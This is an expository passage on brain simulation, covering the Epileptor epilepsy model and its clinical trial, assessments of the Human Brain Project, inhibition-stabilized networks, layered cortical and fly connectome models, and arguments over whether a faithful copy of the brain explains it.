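dx_i/dt = 1 − x_i³ − 2x_i² − z_i + 3.1

dz_i/dt = [4(x_i − e_i) − z_i − K · Σ_j C_ij · (x_j − x_i)] / τ

Here x is the region's activity, which is negative at rest and jumps to positive values in a seizure. The quantity z changes much more slowly, because τ is large. C_ij is the strength of the connection between regions i and j, taken from the scan, and K scales all the connections together. The statistical method has to find e_i, the region's excitability.

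If z falls below about 2.9, the resting state disappears and a seizure begins. The high activity then drives z up, and when z passes 4.1 the seizure state disappears and the region returns to rest. In an isolated region with an excitability below about −2.06, z settles at a level where no seizure occurs. Above that value, the region has seizures by itself. A region with a lower excitability can still have a seizure when its neighbours do, because their x is then higher than its own, which makes the sum in the second equation positive and lowers z.

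The model therefore separates regions where seizures start from regions they only spread to, a distinction that is hard to see in the recordings because both kinds are active. A person can also follow how the equations produce the seizure, which nobody can do with 4.2 million detailed neurons. But the Epileptor doesn't represent the cells, so a doctor can't use a high value of e to work out what is wrong with the tissue.

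Wang, Jirsa and colleagues first tested the model on 53 patients whose doctors had already identified the regions responsible. About 60% of the regions the model picked out were also on the doctors' list. This figure is hard to interpret because the doctors are often wrong too. The 25 patients who had surgery provide a better test. Physics World reports in *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* that an average of about 41% of the regions the model had picked out counted as false positives in patients who still had seizures after surgery, a larger share than in those whose seizures had stopped. We would expect this if the surgeons had missed regions that the model had found. But the group was small, and the researchers already knew how the operations had turned out.

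Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, tried to address the lack of a known correct answer by creating 30 virtual patients from the data of 30 real ones. Researchers know where a simulated patient's seizures start, so they can check whether a method finds the right place. This check can't show whether real seizures follow the same equations as the simulated ones.

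The EPINOV clinical trial is meant to settle whether the model helps patients. It began in June 2019 and recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, patients are randomly assigned to two groups, and surgeons see the model's results for only one group. The main measure of success is whether a patient has no seizures and no disabling side effects 12 months later, according to another copy of the entry on trials.co (2018). Aix-Marseille Université announced at the start that the researchers also planned to run the model afterwards for patients in the comparison group who had surgery, and to compare its predictions with the real outcomes.

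The trial has not yet reported whether patients in the first group did better. At a conference in 2025, Huifang Wang presented two individual cases. In one, the model predicted that surgeons could have stopped the seizures by removing less tissue, but nobody performed that smaller operation. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, an account of the session, puts the end of the evaluation phase in late 2026, with the analysis to follow. Even if the results are good, the company turning the software into a product will have to test its own version before hospitals can use it.

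The Human Brain Project's share of the credit for this work is debatable. Jirsa told Scientific American that he could not have done it without EBRAINS. But the software he used, The Virtual Brain, dates from 2008, and the French state paid for the trial. The Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes' *Closing Ceremony of RHU-EPINOV project* (2023) puts the French grant at about €5.3 million over six years, less than 1% of what the Human Brain Project received.

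### A favourable assessment and a critical one

Pipa and colleagues wrote their ten-year assessment for the European Commission, which had paid for much of the project. The five experts on the panel conclude that the project transformed brain research. They praise the atlas, EBRAINS and the epilepsy model, and report that the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. Those nine targets mainly measured how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed to it, so they provide little evidence of what anyone learned from the platform.

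Frégnac found the results disappointing for so much money. He praised individual scientists and called the epilepsy work an impressive success, but saw no sign of the promised revolution in how researchers think about the brain. He wrote that the technology had advanced a great deal while the main ideas had hardly changed. Fred Wolf, a theorist in Göttingen who left the project after signing the open letter, told Scientific American that he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work.

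Frégnac compared the project with its graphene counterpart, which, according to its own final report, delivered 60% to 70% of the applications it had promised. The comparison is a little unfair, as he partly acknowledged. Engineers can count working products, but scientists have no agreed way to measure how much better they understand the brain.

The two verdicts are closer than their tone suggests. Pipa and colleagues concede that the whole-brain models can't yet represent meaningful processes such as cognition, that work connecting the microscopic level with behaviour is still at an early stage, and that the work on brain-inspired artificial intelligence is fragmented. Frégnac doesn't dispute that the atlases are excellent. They disagree mainly about what should count as success. People who judge the project by the tools it built will tend to side with the panel. Frégnac's standard is the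 relevant one for the question of explanation, and the panel's concessions support him.

### Management, data and method

Much of what went wrong would have harmed a project on any subject, so it isn't evidence against simulation. Frégnac reports that the Human Brain Project created 52 well-paid administrative posts at the start, and that its founders planned to spend 7% to 8% of the budget on administration, as much as on all of theoretical neuroscience. Some French institutions employed researchers for no more than two years to avoid having to offer them permanent jobs, so people often left before finishing long experiments. The Commission also kept changing the project's expert reviewers, and nobody applied the same criteria throughout.

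The problems with data are more relevant. According to Frégnac, the project set aside no significant money to make older datasets compatible with one another, and it gradually moved funds from new experiments to databases and computers. Modellers then filled gaps in the data with predictions, some of them based on other predictions. Frégnac warns that the result describes the models and not the brain. Blue Brain faced the same danger when it inferred most of its wiring. Poor data make a model less faithful, and any explanation drawn from it may be wrong. But better experiments can solve this problem, so it doesn't show that a faithful model would fail to explain the brain.

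The failures of method matter most for explanation. After ten years, Frégnac wrote, researchers had still not decided whether a useful simulation needs only spikes or also the events inside dendrites, the chemical signals that spread between cells, and the glia. They need a theory, or at least a precise question, to determine which details matter, and a larger computer can't provide one. Frégnac would have chosen a few hard problems, assigned 10 to 20 teams to them, and set up a separate group to combine the findings into a theory with testable predictions. He based this proposal on a collaboration of 22 laboratories that all study how mice make the same simple decision.

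Jirsa defends large simulations but sees a related difficulty. A simulated brain can produce travelling waves of activity that nobody programmed into it. The film presents these waves as an encouraging sign, but Jirsa is less impressed because most theorists can derive them from a network's connections with pencil and paper. Comparing the simulation with behaviour would be a more convincing test, but he argues that neuroscientists still lack the concepts to describe human behaviour properly and would probably not recognise a simulated brain that behaved like a real one.

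## What brain models with more or less detail explain

A modeller can find out which details matter to an effect by leaving some out and checking whether the effect still occurs. One example is the paradoxical effect, in which inhibitory neurons fire less when something excites them. It appeared in Blue Brain's detailed model of a column, but it also appears in a model of two equations, which a person can solve on paper.

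### Two equations and a paradox

Let rE be the average firing rate of a population of excitatory neurons and rI that of the inhibitory neurons around them. Suppose the rates settle where

rE = 2rE − 2rI + hE

rI = 2rE − rI + hI

The right-hand side of each equation is the total input to one population. Excitatory neurons add to it, inhibitory neurons subtract from it, and h is the input from outside. Each population fires at a rate equal to its input, or not at all if the input is negative. The coefficients are connection strengths, with values invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

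With hE = 10 and hI = 4, the excitatory rate is 6 and the inhibitory rate is 8. If an experimenter raises hI to 6, for instance by exciting the inhibitory neurons with light, the rates fall to 4 and 7, so the inhibitory neurons fire less even though they receive more outside input.

The light adds 2 to the inhibitory neurons' input, but the excitatory rate has fallen by 2, which removes 4. The inhibitory neurons also inhibit each other a little less, which adds 1. The net change in their input is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, which accounts for the loss.

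The reason the excitatory neurons fall so far is the 2 in front of rE in the first equation, which means that they excite each other strongly. When their rate drops by 2, they lose 4 units of input from each other, more than the drop itself. They can only settle at the lower rate if weaker inhibition makes up the difference, so the inhibitory rate has to end up lower too. If the self-excitation is 0.5 instead of 2, the paradox disappears:

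| Outside input to inhibitory neurons (hI) | Rates with self-excitation 2 (rE, rI) | Rates with self-excitation 0.5 (rE, rI) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6, 8 | 2.4, 4.4 |
| 6 | 4, 7 | 1.6, 4.6 |
| 10 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| 12 | 0, 6 | 0, 6 |

The switch occurs at a self-excitation of 1. *Control of Inhibition-Stabilized Oscillations in Wilson-Cowan Networks with Homeostatic Plasticity* describes the same switch in a similar model, where the inhibitory rate falls when self-excitation is 1.5 and rises when it is 0.5. The table also includes the prediction that once the excitatory neurons are silent, even stronger stimulation makes the inhibitory neurons fire faster again, because they have no more excitation to lose.

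The same dividing line determines whether the excitatory neurons' rate would remain stable if the inhibitory neurons didn't react. Suppose the inhibitory rate stayed at 8. At an excitatory rate of 6, the excitatory neurons would receive an input of 6, so their rate would not change. But if their rate rose to 7, their input would be 2 × 7 − 16 + 10 = 8, which would push it up further. If it fell to 5, their input would be 4, and their rate would keep falling until they went silent. They stay at 6 only because the inhibitory neurons respond to every change. Theorists call such a circuit an inhibition-stabilized network. The paradox is useful to experimenters because it seems to reveal how strongly the excitatory neurons in living tissue excite each other.

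Tsodyks, Skaggs and colleagues (1997), in *Paradoxical Effects of External Modulation of Inhibitory Interneurons*, found the effect by accident in a more complicated model. They were using integrate-and-fire neurons to simulate the theta rhythm, an oscillation of about eight cycles per second in the hippocampus. The only rhythmic input inhibited the inhibitory neurons, so they expected the activity of the inhibitory and excitatory neurons to alternate. Instead, both rose and fell together. The researchers could inspect every neuron in the simulation, but to understand the result they replaced it with two equations, one for the average activity of each population.

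Many modellers had left out the connections between inhibitory neurons because nobody knew what they were for. Without looking for it, Tsodyks and colleagues also found from their equations that a circuit with strong self-excitation is stable only if it has these connections. In the example above, if both populations respond equally fast, removing the −rI from the second equation would leave the rates oscillating after any small disturbance.

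Tsodyks and colleagues tested the theory with recordings from 46 inhibitory neurons in the rat hippocampus. Their equations implied that an inhibitory neuron should follow the rhythm only weakly if it is neither in step with the excitatory neurons nor exactly opposite to them. The recordings fit this prediction loosely, with a correlation of −0.55. This support is indirect, because nobody had yet excited the inhibitory neurons and watched them slow down.

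### The effect in living cortex

Sanzeni, Akitake and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks*. In their mice, all inhibitory neurons carried a protein that makes them fire in blue light. They recorded from the upper layers of the visual cortex while the awake mice looked at a plain grey screen.

An electrode outside the cells doesn't show which neurons are inhibitory, so after the main experiment the team applied drugs that blocked the synapses. With the neurons largely cut off from each other, only those with the light-sensitive protein could respond to the light. This identified 56 of the 167 neurons as inhibitory. In the recordings made before the drugs, 91% of these inhibitory neurons had fired less as the light first grew stronger.

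Several further results fit the two-equation account, although other inhibitory neurons might simply have silenced the ones that slowed. If the account is right, the inhibitory neurons must briefly fire more before they fire less, because their extra activity quiets the excitatory neurons. Sanzeni and colleagues found this increase, which lasted about seven milliseconds and amounted to 0.03 extra spikes per neuron for each pulse of light. They could detect it only because they repeated the pulse 100 times. The inhibitory neurons sped up again at high light levels, starting at the level where the excitatory neurons were almost silent, as in the table.

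The team also fitted a two-population model to the recordings. They measured responses without drugs, with excitatory synapses blocked and with all synapses blocked. This gave them more measurements than the model has parameters, so the model could have failed to fit, but it fitted well. The median estimate of the self-excitation was 4.7 and the most common estimate was 2.5, both well above 1. The paradoxical effect also appeared in touch and motor cortex. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* reports it in mice over a range of light intensities, and Watkins de Jong (2023) reports paradoxical effects in the hippocampus, some in neurons far from the light.

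For this question, a modeller can leave out the branches, ion channels, layers and even individual neurons. Someone who understands the remaining explanation can predict, without running a simulation, that a drug would eliminate the paradox if it weakened the connections among excitatory neurons enough.

### Where two populations are too few

Earlier experiments had often failed to find the effect. Sanzeni and colleagues also failed to find it when they used a virus to deliver a light-sensitive protein to PV neurons only. On average, these neurons did not slow down in weak light. When the team bred mice in which nearly all PV neurons carried such a protein, 24 of 27 identified neurons slowed down. Microscope counts showed that the virus had reached only about half as many cells as carried the protein in these mice.

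The two equations can account for this if we split the inhibitory population in two. Suppose the light reaches 60% of the inhibitory neurons and adds 2 to their input, as before. The excitatory rate then falls from 6 to 4.8. The stimulated inhibitory neurons rise from 8 to 8.2, while the others fall to 6.2. The average inhibitory rate still drops, to 7.4, but an experimenter who can identify only the stimulated neurons sees no paradox. In this example, the paradox returns in the stimulated neurons when the light reaches more than two thirds of the inhibitory population. Sanzeni and colleagues also had to assume a share of 60% for their fitted model to match the virus experiment, but the agreement is a coincidence, since the coefficients here are invented.

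So researchers can't ignore how many neurons the light reaches when they interpret an experiment, even though that number has nothing to do with how the cortex works. *Assessing the Role of Inhibition in Stabilizing Neocortical Networks Requires Large-Scale Perturbation* makes the same point in its title. The reasoning becomes harder with several types of inhibitory neuron, and *Mechanisms underlying the response of mouse cortical networks to optogenetic manipulation* warns that box-and-arrow diagrams are of limited use for predicting the results of such an experiment.

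A more serious problem is that the cortex around the electrode is connected to the rest of the brain. In a preprint from September 2026, *Inter-regional interactions uncouple within-region inhibition stabilization and paradoxical responses*, Wu and Miller analysed models in which each of several regions has one excitatory and one inhibitory population. When excitatory neurons in one region slow down, neurons in other regions respond and send back a changed signal. If the other regions would be stable by themselves, the effect appears when

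self-excitation within the region + feedback through other regions > 1

In one of their simulations, self-excitation is 0.5 in the first region and 0.8 in the second, so neither region needs inhibition to stay stable. But their parameters imply that the loop through the second region adds about 1.0 to the first region's self-excitation, for a total of 1.5, and the paradox appears. In another simulation, the first region's self-excitation is 1.4, but the loop subtracts about 0.9 and the paradox disappears.

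This weakens what experimenters can conclude about a single region. Sanzeni and colleagues' mice had intact brains, so some of the self-excitation could in principle have come through other regions. Wu and Miller didn't measure how strong these loops are in a real brain. They suggest settling the question by stimulating the inhibitory neurons of one region while keeping the activity of connected regions close to normal. Excitation that feeds back on itself still explains the effect, but it is now uncertain where in the brain that feedback runs.

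A model with only two populations of neurons can't explain anything that depends on a distinction it leaves out. It has no layers, so it can't show why one layer fires faster than another, and it can't show what different types of inhibitory neurons do because all its inhibitory neurons are alike.

### A square millimetre of identical neurons

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann built the best-known model that adds the cortex's layers but little else. It represents the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025) reviews what became of it. The review is friendly, since it came out of a workshop for the model's tenth anniversary and Diesmann co-wrote it.

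Potjans and Diesmann wanted to know how the wiring of the cortex shapes its activity, so they removed almost every other difference between neurons. Their model has four layers, each with an excitatory and an inhibitory population. All 77,000 neurons are point neurons with the same equation and parameters. Inhibitory neurons differ from excitatory ones only in that their synapses inhibit and are stronger by a fixed factor. Apart from the strength of the synapses, which is nearly the same everywhere, Potjans and Diesmann had to specify only 72 numbers, which are the sizes of the eight populations and the 64 probabilities of a connection from each population to each, including itself.

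This uniformity makes the model useful for explanation. Because the neurons are identical, if one layer fires faster than another, the cause must lie in the wiring, the population sizes or the input from outside. Plesser and colleagues report that the number of connections each neuron receives strongly influences the firing rates. In a detailed model, cell types differ in shape, channels and wiring all at once, so a researcher would have to separate the effects of each.

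Leaving out the differences between neurons affects the results. When a group led by Antonio Roque kept the model's wiring but gave each population its own type of neuron, the spontaneous activity changed significantly. When they made the neurons fire partly at random instead, hardly anything changed. Researchers who want realistic spontaneous activity therefore need to include the types of neuron but can leave out the randomness.

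Other scientists have used this model far more than is usual in the field. By March 2024, 52 peer-reviewed studies had used it as a component and 233 had cited it. One doctoral student built most of the model, which takes fewer than 400 lines of Python to describe and runs on a laptop. Plesser and colleagues attribute its popularity largely to good documentation and easy access, so its wide use doesn't show that it is more accurate than other models. But its short, readable code also lets other people change its assumptions, as Roque's group did.

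Several extensions of the square-millimetre model show what it could not explain. Sacha van Albada's group modelled all the visual areas in one hemisphere of a macaque's cortex, using an adapted version of the column for each area. The larger model produced slow fluctuations, and patterns of correlation between areas like those in brain scans. These arise from the connections between areas, so a more detailed model of a single column would not have reproduced them.

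Researchers modeling attention chose the details to suit each question. One group joined two columns and reproduced the different effects of attending to a place and to a feature such as orientation. The column had only one kind of inhibitory neuron. A later version added two more kinds and linked them to brain rhythms of different frequencies, but it left out the layers, so it can't show how attention's effects differ between layers.

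Plesser and colleagues say that even a model of 77,000 identical neurons is too complex for a full theoretical understanding of its behaviour, so theorists have derived simpler equations from it. Tilo Schwalger's equations describe whole populations but keep the random fluctuations that come from having a limited number of neurons. For a variant of the column, they run about 150 times faster than the original simulation. Theorists can record every spike in the column, so they can check such equations against it before relying on them.

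Simpler equations don't remove the problem that Prinz and colleagues found in the lobster. Alexandre René and colleagues fitted Schwalger's equations to the activity of a reduced version of the column. They found many sets of parameters that each fitted the data better than any similar set, even though the data came from a simulation in which everything was measured. Some of these sets were worse candidates than others, and telling them apart required another statistical method.

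### The same wiring with and without branches

The models compared so far differ in many ways at once. The Allen Institute made a more controlled comparison for the mouse visual cortex. *Towards multipurpose bio-realistic models of cortical circuits* (Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues, 2020) describes a model of 230,000 neurons in two versions, one with detailed neurons and one with point neurons.

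According to the Allen Institute, each neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other, at the same position and with the same sources and targets. In the detailed version, only neurons within 0.4 millimetres of the centre have branches. Integrate-and-fire neurons surround them out to 0.845 millimetres, so that the detailed neurons aren't at the edge of the model. Both versions have 17 classes of cell.

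Researchers can also show the model films and compare its response with recordings from awake mice that watched the same films. *Brain Modeling ToolKit* describes 17,400 filters that turn any film into spikes that enter the simulated cortex. The filters are based on recordings from the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. Blue Brain's rat model received only bursts of spikes in selected fibres and had no comparable sense of touch.

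Billeh, Cai and colleagues, in *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models*, concluded that the two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates for the questions they investigated. This is probably the most direct evidence that a model of cortical firing rates can do without branches. But the builders had adjusted the strengths of connections in both versions to reproduce recorded activity, which could have compensated for the missing branches. The result therefore shows that point neurons can match the firing rates after such tuning, but not that the same synaptic strengths would work in both versions.

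While tuning the networks, Billeh and colleagues found that they needed particular rules for which classes of cell connect and how strongly. These rules concern the wiring, which the two versions share, and experimenters can look for them in real tissue.

Simple neurons did less well in an earlier model from the same institute. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* (Arkhipov, Gouwens and colleagues, 2018) simulated 45,000 neurons of layer 4 and compared their responses with experiments. An extremely simplified version still did well on many measurements, but its numerical agreement with the experiments was worse. The rules that connected neurons according to what they respond to were critical to the agreement. The simplified version thus predicted fairly reliably which kinds of response the circuit produces, but less reliably how large they are.

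Blue Brain's work on cell assemblies and the test of spike sorting showed that some questions can't be answered with a model that leaves out neurons' branches. A firing rate, by contrast, is a single number per neuron, and many different arrangements of branches can produce the same rate.

In late 2025, the Allen Institute and a Japanese group led by Tadashi Yamazaki reported a much larger simulation. They ran a detailed model of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The model has nearly ten million neurons, more than twice as many as Blue Brain's 2026 model, and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. They presented the run mainly as a technical milestone, which is fair because it shows that a computer can handle a detailed model of this size. Only comparisons with recordings can show whether the model behaves like a mouse's cortex, and the size of the run doesn't explain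 why the model behaves as it does.

Other researchers have kept the simple neurons and given the network a task. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* starts from the Allen Institute's data and tests whether a network of 51,978 neurons with this structure can process images. According to its full title, the network does so robustly. Blue Brain's 2026 model had no such task, and one of its reviewers objected to this. When a network has a task, researchers can remove a feature of its wiring and see whether it performs worse.

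### Wiring diagrams of the fly

Researchers had to infer most of the connections in all these models of mammalian cortex. They no longer have to do this for the fruit fly, because electron microscopists have mapped the neurons and synapses of its whole brain. But Ramezanian Panahi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, pointed out that scientists still could not explain how the neural network of the roundworm *C. elegans* behaves, even though its wiring had been known since 1986.

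In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map of the fly's brain into a simple network of more than 125,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and each neuron's predicted transmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited others. The neurons had no shapes, no individual properties and no activity of their own.

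When the researchers activated the model's neurons for tasting sugar, the activity spread to neurons known to respond to taste, and then to those that make the fly extend its mouthparts. They also used the model to pick out neurons that should trigger feeding, then activated these in living flies with light. About nine in ten of the predictions they could check agreed with experiments. This share slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because any one behaviour involves few of the brain's neurons, so "no effect" is often the right answer. Even so, the model did remarkably well given that it left out almost everything Blue Brain had spent years measuring.

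The model probably works for feeding and grooming because they depend on fairly direct routes from a sense organ to a muscle, so it mainly has to find which neurons lie on the route. Researchers can explain the reflex by following the route, removing a neuron from it and predicting what the fly should stop doing. The model is much less suitable for questions about hunger, sleep or learning, which depend heavily on spontaneous activity, lasting changes in the synapses and chemicals that spread between cells, none of which the model includes.

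In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. The wiring map showed how the cells connect, but not how quickly each type of neuron responds or how strong each type of synapse is. They found these missing values by training the network to detect movement in films, without fitting it to recordings from neurons.

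The responses of the simulated neurons nevertheless agreed with measurements from 26 studies. Training from different starting points produced different networks, as the lobster results would suggest, and the networks that did the task better also tended to match the real neurons better. Training on the task therefore supplied some of the information that the wiring diagram lacks. This approach requires knowing what the circuit is for. Biologists were already confident that these pathways detect motion, but nobody could define the task so precisely for most of the mammalian cortex.

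The obvious next step is to connect a simulated fly brain to a simulated body. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) discusses a version of this, "embodied digital twins" that learn from recordings of both brain activity and behaviour. However, a simulated fly that walks and feeds would be easy to over-interpret. In a real fly, much of the circuitry that moves the legs lies in the nerve cord, outside the brain. If programmers add a ready-made walking controller and the brain model only switches it on, the lifelike steps are evidence about the controller. It would be more informative to cut a connection in the simulated brain and find that the behaviour changes as it does in a real fly with the same cut.

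### Networks trained to predict neurons

The models above all contain some biological structure. Eric Wang and colleagues largely did without it in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025). They recorded from the visual cortex of mice that watched films and trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response from the film and the animal's behaviour. The network's units don't represent particular neurons or synapses in the mouse. Earlier networks of this kind tended to fail on images unlike the ones they were trained on. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on combined data from several mice. With little extra training, it could predict the responses of neurons in a new mouse. After training on natural films, it also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns.

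By that demanding test, a network with no ion channels can copy the visual cortex better than a detailed model can. Researchers can also use it in place of a mouse, showing it a million images to find the few worth testing in a living animal. The parameters it learned for each real neuron also helped predict the neuron's anatomical type, which it had not been trained to do.

But the trained network can't answer most of the questions in this section. It has no inhibitory population, so it can't predict what would happen if light excited the mouse's inhibitory neurons. A two-equation model can, even though it doesn't represent images. The trained network also has no NMDA receptors to block and no layer 4 to disconnect. A researcher can use it to study the effects of changing what the mouse sees, but she needs a model of the circuit to study the effects of changing the circuit.

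Ramezanian Panahi and colleagues described this trade-off in general terms before the network existed. Models that learn from data with few assumptions can reproduce activity well, but they need enormous datasets, and their internal workings can differ greatly from the physics of the system. They argue that science has to answer "why" questions as well as forecast. Mineault and colleagues are more optimistic about trained models, which they place at the level of the brain's algorithms and representations. They place detailed simulations at the level of its physical machinery. On this view, a trained copy of the visual cortex could show how the brain processes images even if the copy's parts look nothing like neurons.

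An artificial network trained to reproduce the responses of a mouse's cortex could contain the algorithm the cortex uses, but researchers can't read it directly because training has spread it over a very large number of connection strengths. The mouse might also use a different algorithm to produce the same responses. To explain the cortex with such a model, researchers have to work out what the network is doing and then check in a living animal that the cortex does the same.

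Some projects now try to combine the two approaches. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* presents a model of the mouse visual cortex with about 67,000 spiking neurons. The researchers based its wiring, cell types and synapses on measurements, then optimised it to match recordings from living mice. They can stimulate its inhibitory neurons and show it images. Because the model was optimised to match the recordings, a good match is only weak evidence that its mechanism is right. The better test is an intervention not used in training, such as exciting the PV neurons with weak light and checking whether they fire more slowly.

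## Whether a faithful copy explains: the arguments and a test on a microchip

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that Blue Brain's model would not explain how the cortex works even if it matched a real rat's cortex down to every ion channel. Others think that building such models is the only practical way to find out. They disagree partly about what "explain" means and partly about what researchers can learn from an exact copy of a system. Two researchers investigated the second question using the chip from an old games console.

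### The argument against the copy

The case against the copy has four steps:

1. A perfect copy of a brain has as many parts and connections as the brain itself.
2. To explain how a brain produces some behaviour, a person has to say which of its details matter for that behaviour, and why.
3. Whoever makes a perfect copy includes every detail, whether or not it matters.
4. The maker of the copy therefore still has the work of explaining to do.

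Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, give a version of this argument that includes a test for understanding. They imagine a model that simulates an animal down to its ion channels and correctly predicts its behaviour. If running the model were the only way to get these predictions, they would be reluctant to say anybody understood the behaviour. Their test comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought that we understand a theory if we can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. For example, physicists can say a lot about how a fluid will flow without calculating every case on a computer.

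The integrate-and-fire neuron passes this test. Its equation was τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I, so under a steady current I the voltage approaches V_rest + R · I. Suppose V_rest is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50 millivolts and R is 100 megaohms. The neuron then fires only if the current is above 20 millivolts ÷ 100 megaohms = 0.2 nanoamperes. Each simulation would show what happens at one current, but this calculation covers all of them. It also shows that τ affects how soon the neuron fires, but not whether it ever does.

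Gao and Ganguli want a hierarchy of models with different amounts of detail, each of which predicts some aspect of behaviour. Comparing the models would show which details matter and, more importantly in their view, which don't. They also want to know about circuits that evolution could have produced but didn't. They cite a study of the network that controls cell division in yeast, in which researchers examined all the networks that could do the same job. There were astronomically many, and only 3% were more robust than the real one, which suggests that evolution favoured robustness. Nobody could have learned this from a perfect copy of one yeast cell, because the copy would contain only the real network.

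The argument is sound for a copy that nobody has experimented on yet, but it doesn't show that the copy can't help with the remaining work. Blue Brain's finding about layer 4 came from cutting connections in the model, and we can learn which details matter from results like this.

The second step also has a gap. Some behaviour may depend on so many details at once that no account short enough for a person to follow would be accurate. If so, a copy might be the best anyone could have. Gao and Ganguli aim for a simple account, but they can't guarantee that one exists for the brain.

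### Marr's three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand a system that processes information. These levels give neuroscientists a common way to describe what a copy leaves out. The table applies them to a machine that adds numbers and to the fly's motion detectors.

| Level | Question | Adding machine | Fly's motion detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
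| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | adding two numbers | finding out which way the image is moving |
| Algorithmic | By what steps? | add each column from the right and carry | compare the light at one point with the light at its neighbour a moment earlier |
| Implementation | With what physical parts? | cogs or transistors | particular cell types and their synapses |

A detailed model describes the brain's implementation. If it is accurate, it also carries out the brain's algorithm, but researchers can build it without understanding that algorithm, just as someone who can't read Finnish can photocopy a Finnish novel without learning its plot.

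Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, thinks most researchers who study neural circuits are looking for something close to an algorithm, though they rarely say so. One of her examples is the idea that the visual system gradually "untangles" images. Pictures of the same object from different angles at first produce very different patterns of activity, but each stage of processing brings these patterns closer together and separates them from the patterns for other objects. This description leaves out almost everything about the neurons and isn't a quantitative model, but researchers can still use it to predict what they should find at each stage.

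The argument against the copy is much stronger for questions about thinking than for questions about medicine. The same algorithm can run on very different hardware, so a researcher studying how people recognise a face may be able to ignore most of what Blue Brain measured. But a drug acts on the hardware, so a researcher studying what it does to the cortex can't ignore those details.

### Tying a model to behaviour

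In 2015 Chris Eliasmith complained that Blue Brain's column was too complex for what it captured. He had explained his objection a year earlier in a lecture, *How to build large, multi-scale, functional brain models*, noting that the large models from the Human Brain Project and IBM did not perceive, move or think in any interesting way. This makes them hard to compare with much of what scientists know about the brain. Eliasmith wants modellers to tie their models closely to behaviour and to be able to vary the amount of detail, and he is wary of anyone who insists that one amount is correct.

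His own model, Spaun, consists of integrate-and-fire neurons connected to a simulated eye and arm. It receives pictures of digits and symbols through the eye and writes its answers with the arm. It can do eight tasks, including copying a digit, recalling a list, counting, and completing a pattern like those in intelligence tests. Like people, it recalls the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

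Eliasmith's group builds such models with a method called the Neural Engineering Framework. They first decide which quantity x each population of neurons should represent, for instance the position of the hand. The next population has to be able to recover x from the firing rates a_i of the neurons, as a weighted sum:

estimate of x = Σ a_i · d_i

A computer finds the values d_i that make the estimate as accurate as possible. The connection from neuron i to a neuron j in the next population then has the strength

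w_ij = α_j · (e_j · d_i)

where e_j is the direction of x to which neuron j responds most strongly and α_j is its sensitivity. If the next population should represent x² instead, the builders fit the values d_i to x² and leave everything else as it was. They can turn a whole algorithm into connections between neurons in this way, one step at a time.

Spaun's builders can explain how it remembers a list because they designed the algorithm. Rasmussen and Eliasmith (2013), in *Modeling brain function*, claim that such models explain a variety of data on behaviour, neurons and anatomy, though they admit that the models are still far from a whole brain. But Spaun's success only shows that neurons could remember a list this way. Another group might write a different algorithm that fits the same data, and the brain might use neither. Blue Brain's builders didn't choose an algorithm, so any that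 appeared in their model would have been evidence about the cortex, but they would have had to find it first.

The demand for behaviour is also too strict as a general rule. Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018), in *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*, list five kinds of large brain model, which differ in how much biological accuracy they need. The most demanding could replace part of a living brain, and the least demanding only shows that a computer can handle a network of that size. Blue Brain's models seem to belong in the middle, among those that reproduce the activity of a part of the brain without reproducing its function precisely. A user who only wants to check whether software sorts spikes correctly doesn't need such a model to count or remember a list.

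### The defence of simulation

Einevoll and colleagues can accept most of the argument against the copy, because they see the simulator as a tool for testing explanations. One of their examples is a disagreement about how the brain perceives. The traditional view is that neurons detect simple features and pass them on to neurons that combine them. A rival theory, predictive coding, holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. Stated in words, both theories fit a great deal of evidence. When researchers build them as networks of particular neurons, the two may predict different results for the same experiment, but working out those predictions requires a computer.

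Einevoll and colleagues call the resulting contest a "biological imitation game", a phrase they take from Koch and Buice. Modellers enter candidate networks, and the ones that best mimic recordings from real brains take the lead. They expect a group of similar models to do about equally well, rather than a single winner, and the group to shrink as more experimental results come in.

They too quote the sentence Feynman left on his blackboard when he died, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." This makes being able to create something necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient. People can have children, for example, without knowing how the human body works.

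The defence works well for a simulator that tests an existing theory, but less well if the theory is supposed to come out of the contest. The leading model would still have an enormous number of parameters, and somebody would have to find out which of them matter. As with the lobster circuits, models can also produce the same activity in different ways, so the leading models may contain several different explanations.

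A philosophical chapter, *Learning from large scale neural simulations*, distinguishes two uses of simulation. Some researchers use a simulation to develop new hypotheses about how the brain works, and others use it to collect data that they can't get from living tissue. The argument against the copy is about explanation, so it hardly affects researchers who want only the data.

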